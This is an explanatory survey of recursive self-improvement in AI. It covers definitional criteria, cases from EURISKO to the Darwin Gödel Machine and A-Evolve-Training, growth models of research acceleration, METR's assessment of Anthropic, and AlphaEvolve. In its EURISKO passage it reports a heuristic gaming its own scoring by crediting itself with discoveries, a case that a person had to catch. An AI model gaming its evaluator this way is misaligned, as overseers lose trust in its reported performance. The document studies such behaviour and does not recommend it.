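The table below applies these criteria to particular systems. Yampolskiy discusses the compiler and the two memory cases, and Genewein and colleagues discuss AlphaZero. Most of the other entries are inferences from the published definitions, and the researchers might place some systems differently. The table has no column for RAND's boundary because none of the working systems listed sets a research agenda or designs its successor in RAND's sense.

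| Case | Yampolskiy: depth of change | Chen and colleagues: who judges | Zhang and colleagues: works on its own description | Genewein and colleagues: mechanism | Duan and colleagues: autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that compiles itself | Self-improvement; gains soon stop | Bounded | Has its source code but can't evaluate it | Code | Level 1 |
| Buying more memory | Not recursive | Bounded | No | None, only more resources | Level 1 at most |
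| Designing faster memory | Can be recursive | Bounded if engineers fix the target | Needs a description of its hardware | Design | Level 2 or higher if the system chose the project |
| EURISKO | Between self-improvement and recursive | Mostly bounded; a person also judged | Partly, its own rules | Code | Parts of several levels |
| AlphaZero | Self-improvement | Bounded; the rules of the game decide | No | Data | Level 1, though it generates its own experience |
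| Model revising its answer | No lasting change to the system | Bounded | No | None, unless someone reuses the answer | Doesn't qualify |
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Recursive | Unclear; its goal constrains every rewrite | Yes, completely | Code | Level 5 in principle |

A compiler that compiles its own code soon stops improving because it only applies transformations that its programmers wrote and never adds new ones. This happens even though it has complete access to its own source code, which suggests that a system gains little from a self-description without some ability to invent and judge changes.

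Yampolskiy counts designing faster memory as recursive self-improvement, but not buying more memory. He also says that hardware mostly makes a system faster, and that improving the improvement process requires new algorithms. By that standard, designing a faster memory chip seems not to qualify either. Buying hardware can also increase the ability to improve, since a laboratory with twice the computing power can test more ideas. The distinction between designing and buying is really about whether the system's own ingenuity produced the gain. Genewein and colleagues similarly treat scaling up and recursive improvement as two different routes to more capable AI.

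The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built **EURISKO** around 1980. Its knowledge consisted of heuristics, rules of thumb such as looking at extreme cases of a promising idea. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as the things they worked on, so a heuristic could modify other heuristics or combine them into new ones. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat used it to design fleets for a national tournament in the war game Traveller, and won both times. He had repeatedly reviewed its results and removed the poor ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent.

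EURISKO could change its own improvement process to some extent, because a new heuristic could help find the next one. Few programs of its time could do this. It also scored each heuristic's value, partly by what it had helped discover. One heuristic that the program created did nothing except add its own name to the list of contributors to valuable discoveries, which raised its score. Someone had to notice that this wasn't an improvement, which is an early example of why Chen and colleagues care so much about the evaluator.

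**AlphaZero**, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. A neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses this output to look several moves ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training adjusts the network to match the moves found by the search and the results of the games. The improved network makes the search better, which produces better training examples for the next round.

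Whether AlphaZero's improvement is recursive depends on whether the procedure for improving must itself change, which definitions of RSI often leave open. AlphaZero becomes better able to produce further improvements, because a stronger player produces more useful games to learn from, but its procedure for improving never changes. Genewein and colleagues classify it as improvement through data with a fixed design. A definition that requires φ to change excludes it. Many definitions mention only the ability to make further improvements, and under these AlphaZero qualifies within its games, although it will never redesign its own network or take up another subject. Requiring the process itself to change is probably better for separating AlphaZero from a system that does AI research, but it can miss loops in which a fixed procedure becomes very powerful.

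When a model finds and corrects a mistake in its draft, the answer improves but the model doesn't change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this "local improvement" and distinguishes it from changes that persist and from changes to how the system makes later updates. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated revision stopped helping after a few rounds, and others in which models without outside feedback often did worse after revising their reasoning. If developers train the next model on the corrected answers, though, the same activity becomes improvement through data.

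**The Gödel machine.** Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this theoretical program in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. The proof has to establish that

U(rewrite now) > U(keep the present code and go on searching)

where U is the benefit the machine can expect, by the measure its designer gave it. The right side includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof shows that waiting wouldn't be better. This is why Schmidhuber could call each rewrite optimal, relative to what the machine assumes about itself and its surroundings.

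The same rule makes the machine impractical. It might prove that one sorting procedure returns the same results as another in fewer steps, but it would have difficulty proving that training a language model on different text will make it a better researcher, because that depends on facts about language, people and research that nobody has written down as axioms. Genewein and colleagues add that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove, so there are real improvements it could not find a proof for. The Gödel machine satisfies more of the criteria in the table than any other case, but nobody has built one that does anything useful at scale.

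### Experiments that replace proof with testing

Later researchers gave up the requirement of a proof. Their programs make a change, measure the result and keep the change if the score goes up. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Zelikman, Lorch, Mackey and Kalai introduced in 2023, is the simplest example, and *Dalek* (2026) describes it as a minimal form of the loop. Its central part is an "improver", a short program that receives another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. The researchers then gave the improver itself as the input:

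Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(û, Iₜ)

Here Iₜ is the current improver, and û measures the average quality of the programs an improver produces. Average performance rose from one round to the next with GPT-4 as the language model but fell with weaker models.

STOP meets the formal criterion for recursion because each round changes the procedure that will make the next change. But the rounds improved results only when the language model was good enough, and made them worse with a poor model. The model's weights stayed fixed, and people supplied the first improver, the tasks and the scoring method. STOP therefore improved a fairly thin layer of code around a language model whose ability came from elsewhere.

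#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the same idea to a complete coding agent. It keeps Schmidhuber's ambition of a program that rewrites itself, but selects changes by testing them, roughly as evolution does. Each agent consists of a language model and a repository of code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The experiment repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, taking into account its performance and how many descendants it already has.
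2. The parent modifies its own repository to produce a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems, and its results help decide whether it will become a parent later.

The archive lets the program return to an agent that scored badly at first but turns out to have good descendants. According to *Beyond Superintelligence*, the agents' score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

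The agents could rewrite their tools and working methods, but not the language model's weights, the benchmark, or the outer program that chose parents and ran the tests. People supplied all of those, along with the first agent and the computing power. Zhang and colleagues say that even systems this sophisticated depend on benchmarks and criteria that humans designed. The system is therefore bounded for Chen and colleagues' purposes, although the agents changed much of how they worked.

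There is a reasonable case for calling it recursive anyway. Modifying an agent's repository is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at modifying itself, and SWE-bench would then measure both abilities. But solving a well-defined software problem differs from finding a good change to an agent, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* warns that the best current agent isn't necessarily the one that can produce the strongest descendants. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent is good evidence that the agents improved at programming, but on its own it is much weaker evidence that later agents were better at improving agents. Testing that would require giving early and late agents the same starting code and comparing the agents they produced from it.

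The later *Hyperagents* removes part of this limitation by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it in one editable program, so that the method of modification can change too. *Dalek* also cites a 2026 result in which automatically improving the code around a model did not consistently beat letting the model spend more effort on each problem, when both approaches had the same feedback and computing budget. The improved code also worked poorly on problems outside the set used to develop it. Some of the apparent gain in such experiments may therefore come from extra attempts or from fitting one benchmark. For this reason, *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, uses the term "self-improvement" only if the experimenters also follow a comparison line of systems, so that readers know what the gain is relative to.

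#### A-Evolve-Training

Unlike STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system described in *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) changes a model's weights, though not those of the model it runs on. The researchers had it post-train Nemotron, a base model with 30 billion weights. Post-training is the further training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The system tried different training techniques over four rounds and used the results of each round to plan the next, without human involvement during the run. Its final model came within one point of the top human entry on the benchmark. Live Science describes the improvement over the rounds as modest.

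The researchers say that a system must at least post-train a "frontier-class" model end to end to deserve any association with RSI, and that theirs has now done so once, in a narrow sense. Even that claim is generous, because a model with 30 billion weights is hardly a frontier model in 2026. They do not claim that RSI is solved or nearly solved, and they acknowledge that they used one base model and one benchmark. They had also checked the space of permitted experiments in advance, so people supplied the model, the goal, the test and the limits of the search.

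The score by itself measures Nemotron's performance. Improving Nemotron makes A-Evolve-Training a better researcher only if Nemotron then does some of the research. The finding most relevant to recursion is that the system changed its own improvement process by revising its rules for what counted as good evidence, in ways its operators say they would not have prescribed. Four rounds with one model provide little evidence of whether the new rules were better than the old ones.

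Companies have started to use similar arrangements in ordinary development. The Chinese company MiniMax had its model M2.7 improve a programming scaffold, the code that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. Without human help, the model ran 100 rounds of analyzing failures, changing the code and testing the result, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a 30 per cent gain on the company's tests. One of the changes was a way to detect when an agent was stuck in a loop. In the wider system for developing models, M2.7 does 30 to 50 per cent of the daily work of running and adjusting experiments. Researchers still set the goals, guide the model and review its output to decide what happens next. The company designed, ran and scored these tests itself, so the figures are better read as a description of its practice than as an independent measurement.

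### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks experiments like A-Evolve-Training offer no credible route to recursive self-improvement. He told Live Science that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades, citing evolutionary computation, which includes genetic algorithms, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behavior according to rewards. But he says no one has built an AI that can independently do the research needed to create a more powerful successor, or one that can do without human expertise and physical infrastructure. He dismisses the idea that AI will "magically" start producing better AIs by itself.

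Bentley's history is right, and it is a useful corrective to papers that present any rising score as new. The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles a genetic algorithm in that it produces variants, scores them and breeds from the good ones. But Bentley's comparison doesn't fully allow for an important difference in how it produces the variants. A traditional genetic algorithm changes its candidates more or less at random, whereas a language model can read a program, work out why it failed and write a specific correction. This makes the search much more effective in programming, and it also means that better models produce better changes.

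He also says that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is too strict as a condition for recursion, since each model could find better ways to train the next one on the same chips. It is more plausible as a claim about how far the process could go without people. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for the results of large experiments, and note that AI can't speed up chip manufacturing arbitrarily.

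The evidence on research itself mostly supports him. In STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training, people chose what to improve and how to measure it. Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says that a truly self-improving system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks on its own. Humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and Yang also considers AI too weak at evaluating its own results. One might object that this is an odd test, since few human researchers could do much with such a broad instruction either. A fairer test would be whether the system can choose a worthwhile problem within a field and recognize when an answer is good.

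Chen and colleagues suggest that this part has been slow to change because choosing a research direction is the hardest kind of judgment to score automatically. A test suite can show within minutes whether a program works, but there is no comparable test of whether a question was worth a year of work. A system that learns from scores will tend to improve fastest on tasks that can be scored automatically, which may be why so many of the experiments concern code.

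Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the gap remains inside the large companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from ideas that AI produced.

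## When improvements speed up further improvement

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training all produced better programs or models, but none of these experiments measured how much one improvement sped up the next. Economists who study innovation usually approach this question by asking how the pace of research changes as a technology gets better. Recursion is then a matter of degree, since an improvement loop may be too weak to keep progress going, just strong enough to keep it steady, or strong enough to make it accelerate.

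### A growth model for research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. A training method that reaches the same level with half the computing power doubles A. Better methods raised A by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, by one simple measure, the training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2.

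The model gives the rate of progress as

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which includes people, AI systems and the computing power they use. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the level rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

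growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If a fixed team of people does all the research and β is 0.5, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before. Similarly, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Suppose also that their effort rises in proportion to A, because a laboratory with algorithms twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and what happens depends on the ratio

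r = λ/β

Growth accelerates if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). The table shows two cases with invented exponents.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | about 0.93 times | about 1.11 times |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months | about 3.7 years | about 8.3 years |

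At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so on paper A becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the exponents would have to change before then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the more modest case in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if outside inputs, such as human labor and training compute, do not grow.

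Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration. A laboratory with an r of 0.7 could reach full RSI and still progress more slowly each year. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but this holds only if improvements don't become harder to find too quickly. Progress can also accelerate without full automation if each generation of models helps the staff enough.

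### Bottlenecks

The simple model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI may help much more with some parts of the work than with others. Imagine a project that takes 100 days, with 50 days of programming and 50 days of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, that part takes about 4 days and the whole project takes about 54:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

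In a hypothetical 100-day project with 50 days of programming, AI that makes programming 12 times faster would make the whole project about 1.85 times faster. Even instant programming would only double the project's speed. If AI could speed up 90 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project would go about 5.7 times faster, because the overall speed depends heavily on how much of the work AI doesn't speed up.

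Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to algorithms. Suppose the computing power needed for training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is quick at first, but the unimproved process soon uses nearly all of the computing power, and further gains in the other hardly matter. The researchers call this a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a limit. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already achieve 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, that figure can at most double.

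AI will probably help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, where testing takes more. A loop in which improvements speed up further improvement could therefore sustain itself for a while and then no longer do so, which makes it risky to extrapolate from a few months of rapid progress.

### Estimates of r and the dispute about computing power

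Researchers can estimate r from the years when people did nearly all of the work. If A grows at a steady rate, research effort must be rising just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, since staff numbers at the leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown at roughly that rate. Dividing these equal growth rates gives an r of about 1.

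An r of about 1 is on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up, and the uncertainty in both directions is large enough that past data don't settle which side r is on. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, which would give an r of about 2.1 if effort still triples. Gundlach and colleagues estimate growth of 2.5 times a year in the text-prediction stage for the largest models, which would give an r of about 0.8. These estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of the training process.

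Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 whether automated AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion", meaning one driven by better algorithms rather than more chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's historical estimates don't imply acceleration without an additional feedback loop. The case for an explosion therefore depends on AI adding much more research effort. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Davidson says that perhaps only dozens of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations, while a company with AI systems of the same ability could run thousands or millions of copies. He thinks capabilities might then increase a thousandfold in a year.

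The main objection is that all those copies would have to share the same chips. A laboratory with enough computing power for 100 experiments a week could still run only 100 after adding a million AI researchers. The AI researchers might choose better experiments and learn more from each result, but it is hard to know how far that would make up for the shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training runs of its models used only 10 per cent.

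This doesn't show that experiments limit progress, because a company with cheap computing power and expensive staff might run many experiments of little value. Whether they do depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of staff and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. That would be expensive, so as an alternative they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

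Computing power might limit the loop in another way, because some better algorithms may work only at a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues find that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability C depends on training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) · T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 20 does nothing more until the laboratory also gets more computing power. If real algorithms behaved like this, even millions of brilliant AI researchers would soon run out of useful discoveries to make. But the pattern may instead exist because laboratories have been increasing computing power every year, which gave them good reason to look for algorithms suited to large models. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms,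 and nobody knows how many they would find.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, objected on different grounds. He told Transformer in 2025 that AI models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. Later progress has weakened this part of his case. At the time, models outperformed human experts on a set of research-engineering tasks for about the first two hours, then fell behind. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, although they still failed most complex debugging tasks. Erdil's wider point, that fully automating AI research would be far harder than automating software engineering, could still be right.

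### Why the loop was not yet self-sustaining

Comparing r with 1 is enough only if research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and follow the loop one step at a time. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

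(return to research) × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The return to research is r. Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for combining the results of many benchmarks. Past data imply a value of about 6.5 for the last factor, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. With r at 1, a self-sustaining loop would need each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its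 research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the system card (a safety document) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15, so they conclude that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining.

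They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and labor is only part of what research needs, so the true value may be well below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The assumption about r matters even more. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it. The conclusion is a reasonable best guess, but it can't rule out a self-sustaining loop, which Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge could emerge in the near future.

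The calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable models earn more, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next models more capable. This loop can run without any improvement in algorithms, and AI companies already benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower. They also face practical limits such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

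Acceleration may also be confined to abilities that are easy to score, such as programming, while performance on messier work improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might later spread, for instance if a system working only to raise its benchmark scores discovered a much more efficient way of learning.

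### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside evidence about a real improvement loop. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and two of the economists behind the growth model, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work there. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic, including test results for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, and spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Before publication, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

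METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

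The confidence interval probably makes the result look more precise than it is. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR mentions that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. It also warns that the index favors tasks with checkable answers. The estimate might instead understate the acceleration, since some growth rates have risen again recently and the AECI has sometimes lagged behind gains in real-world use.

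METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. The estimate of AI's share is much less certain than the claim about compute, and little of the evidence needed to check it is public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

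Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. This was double what employees had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had already advised Anthropic, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of an earlier risk report, to survey more people, frame the questions differently and offer finer-grained answers.

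A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubled pace for the company can both be true if AI leaves enough of the work untouched. The example of the 100-day project gives almost exactly this combination, but only because of the numbers chosen. The polls also don't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. For that, the formula above requires Anthropic's research effort to rise roughly twelvefold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The model in the October poll presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would raise the requirement. The formula also concerns the whole company's research effort, not how productive employees feel.

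Merged code, which a company has accepted into its software, is a less subjective indicator. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers from coding agents alone. The gap between the two figures illustrates why the amount of code is a poor measure of its value: when code is easier to write, people write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

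Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training by itself. METR therefore observed AI automating research under human direction, which already seems to have had a large effect on the pace of progress.

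#### How the findings compare with other evidence

Anthropic's index of the share of its model research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures need some caution. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. But companies probably hand over the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones may take longer to automate. The index also doesn't measure the speed of research, since a laboratory could delegate a quarter of its tasks and go no faster if those tasks weren't holding up the rest.

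Others had seen little or no acceleration in the earlier data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Earlier that year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that Anthropic's rapid releases might be the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks METR's data on unreleased models rule out that interpretation. The data do make it much harder to defend for Anthropic, but they don't cover OpenAI, so they don't affect Naam's reading of its results.

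METR's findings are also compatible with a loop that isn't self-sustaining. Suppose λ is 0.6 and a laboratory suddenly triples its research effort by giving everyone good coding agents. Progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast, but if effort then stays the same, the pace falls again as improvements become harder to find. To tell a single jump from self-sustaining acceleration, researchers would have to see whether the pace kept rising without more staff or computing power. One year of data, during which Anthropic's models, methods and resources all changed, can't show this.

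METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Even if it is right, a year without major bottlenecks doesn't imply that each improvement will produce a larger one.

### Loop strength depends on the whole arrangement

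The growth model gives "self-improving" a more exact meaning, but the quantity it describes isn't a property of any one AI system. Cunningham and colleagues propose another way to estimate how much research effort a more capable model adds:

effort gained from capability = γ · S

S is the share of the research budget spent on running AI models, and γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running models to reach the 15 per cent threshold. If γ is 0.15, even the entire budget would barely be enough.

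If two companies use the same model, with γ at 0.3, and one spends 10 per cent of its research budget on running it while the other spends 50 per cent, the values are 3 per cent and 15 per cent. With everything else equal, the first company's loop is far too weak to sustain an acceleration and the second's is at the threshold, although the weights are identical. The first company could strengthen its loop by spending a larger share of its budget on running the model, and the second could weaken its loop by requiring human approval for every experiment.

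Testing a model on its own can therefore show whether it writes good training code or chooses sensible experiments, but not the strength of the feedback loop it is part of.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on S, the share of research spending that goes on running models. They still had no figure for AI's share of total research spending, even after OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

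## How ordinary AI experiments come to matter for self-improvement

Much of the technology a self-improvement loop depends on comes from research done for other purposes. AI companies use network designs, chips and algorithms that people developed to translate text, draw graphics or run a data center more cheaply. An experiment on how a system processes information can therefore contribute to recursive self-improvement even if nobody intends it to.

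An experiment contributes to recursive self-improvement if its results help an improvement loop produce AI systems that are better at AI research than it otherwise would have, or produce them sooner or more cheaply. The experiment need not involve a system that improves itself, and its results need not be enough to start a loop. Ordinary experiments can contribute in this sense, though not all of them necessarily do. The researchers' intentions don't matter, because engineers who want a better coding model can reuse a published method that was invented for translation.

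The claim matters more now that AI does some of the work of AI development. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in October 2025 that the field had not reached self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Anything that makes those systems better or cheaper to run can now affect their successors. An ordinary experiment can have this effect in at least four ways: researchers may reuse a general method, use an efficiency gain to run more experiments, build models with a tool made for programmers, or learn from someone else's success that an approach works.

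### A general method finds new uses

A method developed for one task may turn out not to depend on that task's details. Other researchers then apply it to other tasks, eventually including parts of AI research, such as programming. This happened with the transformer, a neural network design from 2017.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out to improve machine translation. The leading systems were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The calculation for each word has to wait for the previous one, so it is hard to spread the work over many processors. The transformer instead compares all the words with one another at once, using an operation called attention:

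Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) · V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V hold these lists for the whole sentence. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key gives a score for how much the second word matters to the first. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from becoming so large that the network learns very slowly. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to average the values. In "The bank lowered its interest rates", a high weight on "interest" could help the network choose the German word for a financial bank over the one for a river bank. A 50-word sentence requires 2,500 comparisons, but they can all run at once, while a recurrent network needs 50 steps in sequence.

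The larger version of the model trained for three and a half days on eight chips. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. On English to French, it beat every earlier single model with less than a quarter of the computation used to train the previous best model. Vaswani and colleagues also tried the design on parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and it came close to the best specialized systems with very little tuning. They planned to extend it to images, audio and video, but did not mention computer programs or AI research.

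Nothing in the formula is specific to translation, and a program is also a sequence of symbols. Other researchers later trained much larger transformers on huge collections of text that included source code, and developers then trained those models to use programming tools. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, all current frontier models use the transformer. Claude is one of them, so a design made for translating sentences is now part of a system that does some of Anthropic's research.

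The 2017 experiment deserves only part of the credit, since the later steps took new data, faster chips and much more research. Without it, another group might well have found something similar within a few years. Researchers already used attention as an addition to recurrent networks, and Vaswani and colleagues cite three earlier designs also intended to reduce step-by-step calculation.

### Efficiency gains pay for more experiments

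A more efficient way to run a calculation frees computing power, which a laboratory can use for more or larger experiments. Some of these experiments lead to better models, which may find further ways to reduce computation.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a useful case because some of its savings reached the training of the models it runs on. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, it works as follows:

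1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
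4. The scoring function tests each new version, often on small, easy cases first so that bad versions drop out cheaply.
5. Promising versions go into the database, where they can become starting points for later ones.

In one illustration, the program trains an image classifier with 86.2 per cent accuracy. The model generates changes that double the number of blocks in the network from three to six and add a penalty on large weights so that the classifier doesn't just memorize its training images. AlphaEvolve can then train the new version and measure whether accuracy rises. This procedure resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that AlphaEvolve usually improves a program other than itself.

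Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its agent found a rule for scheduling work in data centers that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The agent also made a kernel, a small program for a heavily used calculation, 23 per cent faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which suggests that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. The agent sped up another kernel, which carries out the attention calculation in transformers, by up to 32.5 per cent. Optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

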